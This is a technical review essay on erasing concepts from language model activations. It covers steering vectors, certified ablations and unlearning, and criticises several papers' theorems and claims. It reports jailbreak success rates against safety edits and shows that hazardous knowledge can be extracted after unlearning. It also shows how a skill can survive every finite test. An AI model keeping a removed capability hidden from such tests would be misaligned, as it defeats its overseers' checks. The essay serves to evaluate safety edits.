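Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that erasing a concept so that no classifier can recover it always ruins the representation. Their theorem assumes only that h has finite variance and is statistically dependent on Z. It states that, among all functions r for which r(h) is fully independent of Z, the constant function that replaces each activation with the overall average has strictly lower distortion than any other. They conclude that nobody can perfectly erase a harmful concept while preserving benign information.

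The theorem is false as stated. Let h = (U, Z), where U and Z are independent, U has mean zero and variance one, and Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The map from (U, Z) to (U, 0) keeps U, and its output is independent of Z. Its distortion is the variance of Z, which is 1. The constant map also discards U, so its distortion is 2.

In their proof, Yang and colleagues expand the distortion into two squared terms and a cross term. They wrongly argue that the cross term is zero because r(h), being independent of Z, is constant once we know Z. Independence only means that knowing Z doesn't change the distribution of r(h), which can still vary with h within each group. In the counterexample, the cross term is E[U²] = 1, and including it gives 1 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 1, the correct distortion. They also restate the LEACE result as if zero covariance made r(h) independent of Z, but the poison example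 shows that r(h) can have zero covariance with Z and still depend on it.

A weaker claim does hold. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures what an eraser keeps in bits. H(h) is the entropy of the activation, the number of bits needed on average to specify it, and I(h; Z) is the number of bits that it gives about the concept. For activations that take finitely many values, every perfect eraser satisfies

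I(r(h); h) ≤ H(h | Z) = H(h) − I(h; Z)

Erasing a concept therefore removes at least as many bits of information as the activations contained about it. In the poison example, h has two bits, one of which is harmfulness. The edit to (h₁, 0) removes only that bit, so it meets the bound exactly.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that an eraser can reach the bound if the concept groups never share an activation and their distributions are the same up to relabelling. For instance, if each group has two equally likely activations, the eraser maps one activation from each group to one output and the other two activations to a second output. If the distributions don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but keeps less information. In extreme cases, such as when h takes only two values, one for each group, the only perfect eraser is the constant map.

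### Training the model to make the concept linear

The remedy Yang and colleagues propose doesn't depend on their theorem. The boundary between harmful and harmless prompts looked nonlinear in their plots of activations, so they try to make it linear through training. Their method, concept concentration, rewrites the training responses so that the model first reasons about a request, then lists the concepts involved, checks them for unsafe ones, and answers or refuses.

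They trained two simple kinds of edit on 10,000 illegal instructions and 60,000 helpful ones, with and without the rewriting. LoFiT adds a learned vector to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT makes a low-rank change to the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting lowered the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 44.9% to 10.4% for LoFiT and from 44.3% to 22.4% for ReFT. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 40.0% to 16.9% for LoFiT and from 39.5% to 20.6% for ReFT. Average scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed. For LoFiT on Llama, they went from 43.6% to 44.3%. Refusals of safe prompts also fell on Qwen, from 32.8% to 21.2%.

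Each comparison holds the form of the edit fixed and changes only the training data, so the high success rates on the original data weren't due to a limit of the form. It is less clear that the gain comes from making the concept more linear. The evidence for linearity is a two-dimensional plot and a proof about a simplified model that relies on several approximations. Writing out the reasoning before answering could help even if it doesn't make the concept more linear. The trained models also don't erase harmfulness in the theorems' sense, because they have to detect it to refuse.

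Affine concept editing, a baseline that needs no training, kept jailbreak success on Llama to 9.3%, but the edited model averaged only 7.3% in mathematics and coding. LoFiT's added vectors are a simpler form of edit than an affine map but left these abilities largely intact, so simplicity alone is a poor explanation for the severe damage.

### When perfect erasure keeps everything else

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give conditions under which an eraser removes only the concept. They assume that h = F(U, Z), where Z is the concept and U is everything else in the activation. They also assume that U is independent of Z and that F, though unknown, maps different pairs (U, Z) to different activations. The counterexample above, h = (U, Z), is the simplest case.

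Their eraser is an encoder e, which turns h into a code e(h). A decoder d receives the code together with the true concept label and tries to reconstruct h. The theorem, which they state for discrete variables, is that if the code is independent of Z and the reconstruction is always perfect, then

I(h; e(h)) = H(h | Z) = H(U)

so the code keeps as much information as any perfect eraser could. To prove it, they first use the independence of the code and Z to show that I(h; e(h)) = H(h | Z) − H(h | e(h), Z). The last term is the uncertainty about h that remains once we know the code and the label, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a code. In practice, the training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for statistical dependence between code and concept.

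The assumption that U and Z are independent matters because, as Simai and colleagues remark, if they are dependent, part of U reveals the concept, and an eraser can't both preserve all of U and erase Z. They simulated this with a U of three coordinates, varying how strongly the first depended on the concept, from not at all to completely. A classifier trained on the code stayed close to chance throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover as its dependence on the concept increased.

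He and colleagues prove a sharp version of this conflict for linear guardedness. Suppose we want to keep a two-valued task label W. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average edited activations for W = 1 and W = 0, and suppose that within each of these task groups the average doesn't depend on Z. Then the averages of the two concept groups differ by

(P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)) · (m₁ − m₀)

Overall erasure requires this product to be zero. If the task and the concept are associated, the first factor isn't zero, so m₁ must equal m₀ and the linear signal for the task disappears. If that signal remains, the concept must still be linearly detectable within at least one task group. The argument uses only the averages of the edited activations, so it applies to every form of edit.

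They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and the diagnosis became harder to predict. A variant that equalises the averages only within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost linear performance on the task. Chest tubes could still be predicted from the diagnosis, but they regard that as unavoidable if the diagnosis is to remain usable.

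### Tests of nonlinear erasure on real representations

Simai and colleagues tested their method on short biographies labelled with profession and gender. With activations from BERT, an older language model, a classifier could predict gender from their code with about 56% accuracy, close to the 53.7% that comes from always guessing the majority. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with about 80% on the original activations. At the same gender accuracy, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) had a profession accuracy of about 56%, or 61% when it also used the profession labels. Since both methods are nonlinear, the difference comes from what each one optimises. Simai and colleagues' method didn't erase race perfectly from two datasets of tweets. A statistical test found no dependence between the code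 and race in samples of 1,000, but did find it in at least half of the samples of 5,000.

They also tried the method on text generation, training the autoencoder on the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B with toxicity as the concept. To steer the model, they encoded each activation and decoded it with the label "non-toxic". A code of 512 numbers produced unusable text, with a perplexity of 2,807 compared to 3.44 for the untouched model. Encoding and decoding without changing the label degraded the text in the same way, so the cause was poor reconstruction, not the removal of toxicity.

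An autoencoder with a code of 2,048 numbers, trained on the last four prompt positions instead of only the last, gave a perplexity of 10.9 and cut the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050. Passing activations through it without changing the label gave a score of 0.145, so changing the label accounts for most of the reduction.

Simai and colleagues got much more fluent text by keeping the original activation and adding only the difference between its non-toxic and toxic decodings. To compare this version with other forms of edit, they varied each edit's strength and compared results where the continuations stayed equally close to the prompt's topic. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity.

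| Form of edit | Topic similarity about 0.35 | About 0.30 | About 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 0.076, 4.03 | 0.047, 4.98 | 0.029, 6.60 |
| Affine map | 0.078, 3.94 | 0.034, 5.28 | 0.018, 7.66 |
| Nonlinear edit | 0.074, 3.81 | 0.037, 4.77 | 0.018, 6.86 |

The nonlinear edit did somewhat better overall. At low strength the constant vector was almost as good, but the gap in toxicity widened as the edits became stronger. Even with strong edits, most of the damage to fluency and topic was common to all three forms. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, because the topic of a prompt alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

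Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to spare other information in a different way. They assume that natural activations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that edits do less damage if they stay close to it. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier for the concept and computes which change to each activation would most affect the classifier's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary. It then moves the activation a small step and repeats the process, regularly retraining the classifier to find any remaining information about the concept. The strongest version first applies LEACE and a second simple projection.

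One study compared erasers on 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) by training a new classifier to detect each concept after erasure. It limited damage by letting accuracy on a control concept fall by at most three percentage points. After LEACE, the new classifier's accuracy was on average 18.6 points above what always guessing the majority class would achieve. After Obliviator it was 4.0 points above that baseline, and after the strongest version of MANCE it was at the baseline, in the 37 of 39 cases where that method stayed within the damage limit. The comparison favours iterative methods somewhat, because the best step from each run was chosen using the test results, and LEACE has only one step.

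When Avitan and colleagues removed the restriction to the surface but kept the nonlinear classifier, 9.8 points of leakage remained and only 30 cases stayed within the limit. A flexible edit thus did worse with a poor search than with a better one. They also erased 40 attributes from image representations of faces. With a limit of one point, MANCE stayed within it for 39 attributes when the controls were the five least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Lipstick, for example, has an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with being labelled male. More flexibility reduces the damage in such cases, but the association between the concepts still limits what an eraser can keep.

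### Information in a representation and behaviour of the model

All of these theorems concern what a classifier could learn from the activations, which may differ greatly from what the model does with them. In the toxicity experiment, passing Qwen's activations through the 512-number code without steering lowered a topic classifier's accuracy only from 52.0% to 49.1%, yet the text generated from the resulting activations was unusable. The information measure has the same weakness. An eraser that scrambles the activations reversibly loses no bits, but later layers were trained on the original arrangement and may not be able to use the new one.

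Erasing a concept at one point also may not remove it from the model. Simai and colleagues edited the final layer because attention in later layers partly undid edits to earlier ones by drawing on unedited token positions. Even perfect erasure would leave the unwanted behaviour unchanged if the model never used the erased information.

Perfect erasure would be the wrong goal for many safety edits. If a developer removed all information about harmfulness from a layer, everything computed from that layer would also be independent of harmfulness, so the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate.

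## Exact proofs about edits in very small networks

Unlike the erasure theorems, some proofs directly concern an edited model's behaviour. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a continuous region, instead of testing a sample. This limits them to very small networks, from one with two inputs and 16 hidden neurons to a two-layer transformer.

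### How a solver checks every input

Each network has one output for skill A, which the edit should remove, and one for skill B, which the edit should keep. A skill fires when its output is above zero. In the two-input network, both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Skill A depends on the first input, and skill B should fire when the second exceeds 0.5. An edit removes A over a region if A's output is zero or less throughout that region. An edit preserves B if B still fires exactly where it should.

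To prove such a claim, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, a program that decides whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution. They write every weight as an exact fraction and every ReLU as a choice between two cases, then have Z3 search the region for an input that violates the claim. If Z3 proves that none exists, the claim holds at all of the region's infinitely many points. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample.

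The certified radius is how far the sides of the region can move outward before the claim fails. One claim is that B fires whenever the second input is between 0.6 and 1. Since the rule's threshold is 0.5, even a perfect network can't have a radius above 0.1, and the unedited one reaches 0.0996. If an edit lowered the radius to 0.07, B would still be right everywhere in the original region, but errors would begin at 0.53 instead of just above 0.5. Measuring the radius can therefore reveal a loss of margin before accuracy on the region falls.

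### A theorem for one hidden layer

The paper's fourth proposition compares ablation with steering in networks with one hidden layer. Hidden neuron j computes pⱼ(x), a linear function of the input plus a constant, and B's output is

B(x) = b + Σ wⱼ ReLU(pⱼ(x))

where wⱼ is the weight that B gives to neuron j. A's output has the same form with its own weights. The neurons that produce skill A make up its circuit.

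Ablation sets the outputs of the circuit's neurons to zero, so it is a projection edit that deletes those neurons' axes. If B gives all of these neurons a weight of zero, they contribute nothing to its output, so ablation leaves B unchanged on every input. If B uses some of them, ablation changes B too, by an amount that depends on the input.

A steering vector adds s·vⱼ to each pⱼ, where s is the dose. A neuron that stays on passes the whole change on to B, and a neuron that stays off passes on nothing. Until the first neuron switches on or off, B's output therefore changes by exactly

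s · κ(x), where κ(x) is the sum of wⱼvⱼ over the neurons that are on at x

This is the overlap between the steering vector and the direction that B reads, counting only active neurons, so the damage differs between inputs. Suppose B's output is ReLU(p) − 1 and p = 3 at some input, so the output is 2. If steering lowers p by 0.5 per unit of dose, the output reaches zero at dose 4, and B no longer fires there. At dose 6 the neuron switches off, and the output stays at −1 at higher doses.

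If the vector only shifts neurons that B ignores, B is unchanged at every dose, so a constant shift is as harmless as ablation. Suppose we subtract s from pⱼ for the circuit's neurons only, where s is at least as large as the highest value that any of these pⱼ can take. The ReLU then keeps all of these neurons at zero on every input, so the steered network computes the same function as the ablated one and every certified radius is the same. This works because the shift comes before the ReLU, as in the earlier example where a change of bias acted as a gated edit.

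Raising the dose can bring back a skill that a lower dose removed. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose values before the ReLU are always 1, 2 and 3. A weights their outputs by 4, −4 and 2 and then subtracts 1, so its output is 1 and the skill fires. Subtracting 1 from each neuron's pre-ReLU value lowers A's output to −1, but subtracting 2 brings it back to 1, because the neuron with the negative weight now outputs 0. At doses of 2.5 or more, the skill stays off. This reversal can't happen if A gives no neuron in the circuit a negative weight.

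### What the edits cost skill B

Uddin and colleagues tested the theorem on one network that keeps the two skills separate and another in which they deliberately entangled them. They also applied edits to deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their steering vector is a difference of average activations, the common method described earlier.

| Network | Edit | B's radius before | B's radius after |
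|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, separate skills | Ablation | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Two inputs, separate skills | Steering, dose 4 | 0.0996 | 0.0908 |
| Two inputs, separate skills | Steering, dose 16 | 0.0996 | 0.0656 |
| Two inputs, entangled skills | Ablation | 0.0961 | 0.0961 |
| Two hidden layers | Ablation | 0.0938 | 0.0742 |
| Small transformer | Ablation | 0.0344 | 0.0125 |

On the network with separate skills, B lost about 0.002 of its radius per unit of steering dose. Even at the smallest dose that removed A, B's radius was smaller than before the edit. The steady decline is a measurement, since the theorem concerns B's output at each input, not its radius. B was still correct throughout its original region at doses 4 and 16, but it failed there at a high enough dose.

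Steering aimed only at the circuit's neurons left B's radius unchanged on both two-input networks. Steering by the difference of averages is also a constant shift, so the form of the edit can't explain why it damaged B. By the theorem, it must have shifted neurons that B uses. In these networks, then, the method failed to find a good edit of the same form. Aiming the shift requires knowing which neurons make up the circuit, which is much easier to find out with 16 neurons than with millions.

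The small transformer is a harder case. Its activations have eight entries, and it processes sequences of six tokens. Skill A's circuit consists of an attention head and three neurons, and A still fires if only the attention head or only the neurons are switched off. Ablating the whole circuit removed A but reduced B's radius by nearly two thirds. So Uddin and colleagues' conclusion that surgical edits such as ablation remove a skill with provably no collateral damage holds only if the kept skill doesn't use the circuit.

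No steering dose removed A while preserving B in this transformer. The form of the edit may matter more here, because an attention head has no ReLU to hold its output at zero, and adding a constant can't cancel an output that varies with the input. But trying one vector at many doses doesn't rule out a better vector, and the one-hidden-layer theorem can't establish whether one exists.

A richer form of edit can also do more damage. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value, so the change it makes depends on the feature's original value, which varies with the input. In a small network where skill A was split across three features, clamping left skill B with a radius of 0.064, compared with 0.100 after ablation.

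Even after an edit removes a skill, the skill's output can still depend on the input. Uddin and colleagues gave the solver two copies of the edited network, with inputs that differed only in the part relevant to A, and had it find the largest possible difference between A's outputs. Ablation reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001 on the separate network, but only from 63 to 10 on an entangled one. A's output in the entangled network stays below zero, so the skill is gone, but the output still carries information that a perfect eraser would have deleted.

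### Proofs for an edit confined to one region

Exact guarantees for edits predate this work. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows how to change a single layer so that the network's output is provably correct at every point of a polytope (a region with flat sides). The method uses a modified type of network that separates the neurons' on-off pattern from the values they pass on.

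Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, prove a guarantee for a conditional edit. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Their patch adds a correction of the same form to the faulty region. A small support network outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, which keeps the correction from affecting inputs away from the region. In their example, the output should stay between 0 and 2 but is 2.6 at the input (0.9, 0.9), and the correction −½x₁ − ½x₂ lowers it to 1.7.

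Fu and Li point out that limiting an edit to a few weights or one layer doesn't limit how much of the network's behaviour changes, because even a single weight can affect outputs everywhere. Their patch adds many new weights but changes behaviour in only one region of the input space. Within that region, though, the correction is still linear plus a constant, so it can't always separate target inputs from kept inputs.

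### How far the proofs reach

The solver's work grows exponentially with the number of case splits in the network. For a transformer with activations of width eight, one attention head and six tokens, a proof that allowed for noise took 230 seconds. With width 16, two heads and eight tokens, the solver hadn't finished after 30 minutes.

For a larger, standard transformer of width 64, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the outputs. Any claim this method proves is true, but it may fail to prove some true claims. They found no separable circuit to ablate, so their edit blocked attention to particular positions instead. Accuracy fell to chance on skill A and stayed at 100% on skill B. They proved that the removal holds up to a radius of 0.0091, and an attack first broke it at 0.03, so the largest radius at which it holds is between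 those values.

That radius measures noise added to the token vectors. Replacing one token with another changes the vector by at least 2.94, about 324 times the radius, so the proof covers small numerical disturbances around the tested sequences but not rewording. The exact proofs for the smaller transformers cover every possible sequence of tokens.

Other verification tools are also far from the scale of language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of image transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers had removed layer normalisation, a standard component, from these models. A language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

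Besides a small network, these proofs need a skill with an exact definition, such as adding two numbers modulo 5 or checking whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Nobody has an exact rule for which answers about a drug's toxic dose would help a poisoner, so even a much faster solver would have no precise statement to prove.

### Why passing every test doesn't prove removal

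The paper's third proposition concerns black-box tests, which check only the model's outputs. For any finite set of test inputs, there is a model and an edit that passes every test, provably preserves B, and still leaves A working on some inputs. Those inputs can make up as small a share of the region as we like.

The proof constructs such a model. A finite set of tests always leaves a gap somewhere along the first input, say between c − w and c + w. Three extra neurons can produce a tent-shaped function that is zero outside the gap and rises to a peak of height H at its centre. The model adds this tent to A's output and subtracts H/2 everywhere. Before the edit, A's main circuit is strong enough for the skill to work normally. Ablating that circuit leaves A's output at −H/2 on every test input but positive in the middle half of the gap, where the skill survives.

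Choosing each test input based on earlier outputs doesn't help if the tester follows a fixed rule. We can run the tester on a properly edited model, record the inputs it tries, and put a tent between them in a second model. The tester will try the same inputs, get the same outputs and approve the second model too. The proposition doesn't cover randomized testers or methods that inspect the weights, as the solver does.

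Such failures also arose without anyone constructing them. Among 160 small networks that Uddin and colleagues trained normally, three edits passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random inputs, but the solver found other inputs where A survived. A did not survive on any of two million further random inputs, so with 95% confidence it survives on at most 1.5 millionths of the input space.

Two million clean random tests are strong evidence that failures are rare on inputs of that kind, though not that they are absent, so Uddin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that passing a test suite is not evidence of removal. How much a rare failure matters depends on how people use the model. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries, a failure rate of 1.5 in a million would mean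 1,500 failures. The paper also found prompts for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, so even testing the right prompt once may not be enough. An attacker also searches for the inputs that still cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) show in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that ordinary tests can overstate how much knowledge an edit removes from a language model. They tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B with two unlearning methods, RMU and simNPO. On the standard multiple-choice test, the edited models scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Under the most successful of several attempts to extract the knowledge, the RMU model scored 28% and the simNPO model 60%.

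*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes a more cautious test, which can also return the verdict "uncertified". It certified unlearning in about a third of cases and abstained in the rest, but an attack that only suppressed answers still defeated the tests in a quarter of cases. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can behave identically on every input and yet differ after one more harmless training step, so even complete knowledge of a model's outputs wouldn't reveal how it will respond to further training. Its experiments deliberately produced such fragile models through adversarial training, and it is unknown whether they arise naturally.

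Tests of collateral damage have the same weakness, because a narrow dip in B's output can fall between test inputs just as a tent in A's can. A benchmark can also miss larger losses if its questions are too far from the target. When Diamant and colleagues applied RMU to another model, Zephyr 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its accuracy on 100 safe questions close to the hazardous biology fell from 98% to 47%.

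## When a fixed steering vector changes the behaviour it targets

Steering vectors tend to do more collateral damage when they are applied more strongly. The damage therefore depends partly on how strongly a vector must be applied to change the behaviour it targets, if it can change that behaviour at all.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added steering vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with doses from 1 to 20, and had another language model score the answers. For most behaviours, the target trait grew stronger, peaked and then weakened as the dose increased, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout.

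In Bas and Novak's study, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model, both for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). But for impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. Relevance averaged 44 under steering and about 80 under prompting, though the steering average covers all trials, apparently including those with far too high a dose. Like most studies of steering reliability, theirs mainly tested adding behaviours, whereas a safety edit usually has to remove one.

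Because the later layers are nonlinear, a steering vector's effect on the output needn't be proportional to its dose. The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* approximates the change in the model's loss at dose a as

sa + (c/2)a² + (t/6)a³

where s is the slope at dose zero, c the curvature and t the third derivative. The effect is roughly proportional to the dose only while the last two terms are small compared with the first. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method of finding the direction, proportionality failed at a dose of 1, a common default, on 92% of inputs in the median case.

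However, losing proportionality doesn't necessarily cause damage. One benchmark requires a model to lose dangerous knowledge while its general ability stays above a set floor. A fixed dose 3 to 54 times larger than the formula recommends met both requirements. The recommended doses removed less of the knowledge and still lowered general ability below the floor.

### Linear accessibility and the three regimes

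Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to predict whether steering will work. A language model turns its final activation into a score for every token by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix called the unembedding. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the activation at an earlier layer. The prediction uses a concept's linear accessibility at a layer, which is the share of prompts for which the logit lens already ranks the correct token first, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

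Billa compares this with a nonlinear probe, a small network trained to adjust the activation before it reaches the unembedding. The probe gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. A large gap means the layer holds the information needed for the answer, but in a form the unembedding can't use.

There is a simple reason to expect accessibility to predict steering. A vector added to the residual stream at one layer is still part of the sum at the end. If we ignore how the later layers react to it, its effect on the token scores is roughly the unembedding applied to the vector. Steering then works if this product favours the target token. Billa distinguishes three regimes:

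| Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | No steering method works |
| High accuracy | Low accuracy | A difference of averages fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High accuracy | High accuracy | A difference of averages works |

To test the prediction, Billa built families of prompts that each have two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and steered towards one answer using a difference of average activations. Across 24 families, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer correlated with the largest gain in the target word's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in the five models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, the continent family reached an accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. The "dangerous" and "safe" family had an accessibility of zero, and the target's probability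 rose by only 0.001.

Concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no effect account for part of this correlation. Among families with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. Accessibility is also much higher on prompts that the model answers correctly. In a separate set of five tasks, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the rest. A zero for "dangerous" may therefore mean only that the model rarely completes these prompts with the right word, and the model may still have a usable representation of danger.

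One exception is the family "even" and "odd", which had a moderate accessibility of 0.27 but gained only 0.006. When Billa multiplied the family's steering vector by the unembedding matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. For sequences such as the days of the week, the nonlinear probe was over 90% accurate by layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers, but accessibility stayed at zero until layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. Billa also compared the gain in the target's probability with the damage, measured as the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, by dividing the first by the second. For sequences, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at layer 23 and 0.09 at layer 13.

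The middle layer scores badly on this ratio because steering there had almost no effect on the targeted behaviour, not because it did more damage. Across concepts, damage depended mainly on the length of the vector (rank correlation 0.96). The vector for "odd" was about an eighth as long as the continent vector and did very little damage, but its gain per unit of damage was about the same (3.4 against 3.3). Finding out which of the two concepts causes more damage when steered would require increasing the steering strength for "odd" until the effects matched.

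Billa's framework is an empirical diagnostic for one way of building vectors. It doesn't prove that any concept is beyond the reach of all linear interventions, though Liu (2026) describes it that way in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Billa also didn't test nonlinear steering in the middle regime.

The middle regime also doesn't show that a concept is nonlinearly encoded, because the logit lens is only one linear readout and a different one may succeed where it fails. On geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma, an affine correction learned from general text raised the logit lens's accuracy from 26% to 70%. A vector trained for its effect on the output could also use the later layers, which the simple argument ignores. Liu cites work on vectors that steer a model even though the logit lens can't decode them.

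### A signal that a probe can read but steering can't use

Liu's own experiments concern medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually, but not always, answers correctly. The model answered each question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled any wrong answer of more than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of wrong answers are that long, so in practice the label covers nearly every wrong answer to these questions.

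A linear probe on the activation at the end of an answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other error" would score 66.7%, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, and a probe for that task reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, the layer and the dose. None reliably raised the model's accuracy. Liu describes the effect of all 29 as about zero, but the paper's tables show that seven significantly lowered accuracy, by as much as 12.1 percentage points.

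Even the configurations with no net effect changed many answers. One typical vector corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. Because the unedited model got about two thirds of the questions right, the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of these changes come from random sampling, since the unedited model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

Liu explains the failure by entanglement and measures it with a specificity ratio. For each of three kinds of error (overthinking, wrong facts and broken reasoning), Liu computes a vector of length one that points from the average activation of the wrong answers to that of correct answers. The average of the three vectors gives a shared direction. If v is one of the vectors and u is the shared direction, scaled to length one, then

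specificity = 1 − (vᵀu)²

This is the share of v's squared length that is perpendicular to u. For overthinking it was 0.119, which puts the two directions about 20 degrees apart, and Liu gives 0.21 as an upper limit. The shared direction points towards correct answers on average, yet adding it to every question produced the loss of 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction with a projection edit lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions, tested on 300 questions, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction when it answers correctly. Liu acknowledges that the error signal may share a direction with useful computation, or that the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning.

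Refusal, which Liu could steer, had a specificity of 0.999. This score is less informative than it looks, because the refusal vector wasn't one of the three averaged to form the shared direction, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.9998. When Liu included refusal in the average, its specificity was 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335, so refusal still scored higher, but by less. Steering also had a modest effect on refusal. It raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, and steering the other way didn't reduce them.

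The failure to fix the errors isn't explained by a signal that linear methods can't read, because nonlinear probes hardly beat linear ones. Small neural networks classified the errors no better than linear probes did, and another nonlinear method raised the probe's score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones only from 0.720 to 0.734. These results don't support the idea that a nonlinear edit would have fixed the errors.

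A probe's accuracy doesn't settle what an edit can do, however, and Liu found one nonlinear edit that helped. Liu trained a small network to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average for correct answers, while changing the activations of correct answers as little as possible. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This is weak evidence about form, because the gain is smaller than the spread between runs of the unedited model, and the edit, unlike the steering vectors, was trained as well as nonlinear. Comparing it with an affine edit trained on the same objective would separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of training. Eleven of the 29 configurations used "subspaces" of up to five directions, but each still added one fixed vector to every question, so they don't test a higher rank either.

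The probe may also detect the error too late. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The signal develops as the model writes its answer, so it could be a consequence of the error rather than its cause. In that case, changing the signal wouldn't repair the answer, whatever the form of the edit. Having the model answer ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so other methods can avoid many of the errors.

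### Inputs that need different vectors

A vector that works well on average can still fail on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to compute each vector pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were better separated along the vector.

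Braun concludes that steering fails because a linear form is too restrictive for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The correlations are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it, because activation differences can also point in different directions when the prompts are poor examples of the behaviour or vary in irrelevant ways. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors had distinct directions but similar overall performance, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer whichever prompts were used. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from one bad set of prompts, although all seven vectors were computed with the same averaging method.

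Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). This may not contradict Braun, who measured how far apart two groups lie along the vector. They describe separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and neither matches Braun's measure.

Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why one vector suits some inputs and not others, which they call the cylindrical representation hypothesis. Take an input with activation h, and let h* be an activation that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The ideal edit for this input adds the difference d = h* − h. Gao and colleagues assume that d is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

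d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

where each aᵢ is a concept's direction and αᵢ is the amount of it. Each contribution has a part along d and a part perpendicular to d. The parts along d must add up to d, so the perpendicular parts must cancel.

Suppose d = (2, 0), where the target concept contributes (1.5, 1) and all other concepts together contribute (0.5, −1). The steering vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) make the same angle with d, but the first deviates towards the target concept and the second towards the others. If the hypothesis is right, the first will bring out the concept sooner. In higher dimensions, d is the axis of a cylinder around the input, and the direction in which a steering vector deviates from d determines whether it falls in a sensitive or an insensitive sector.

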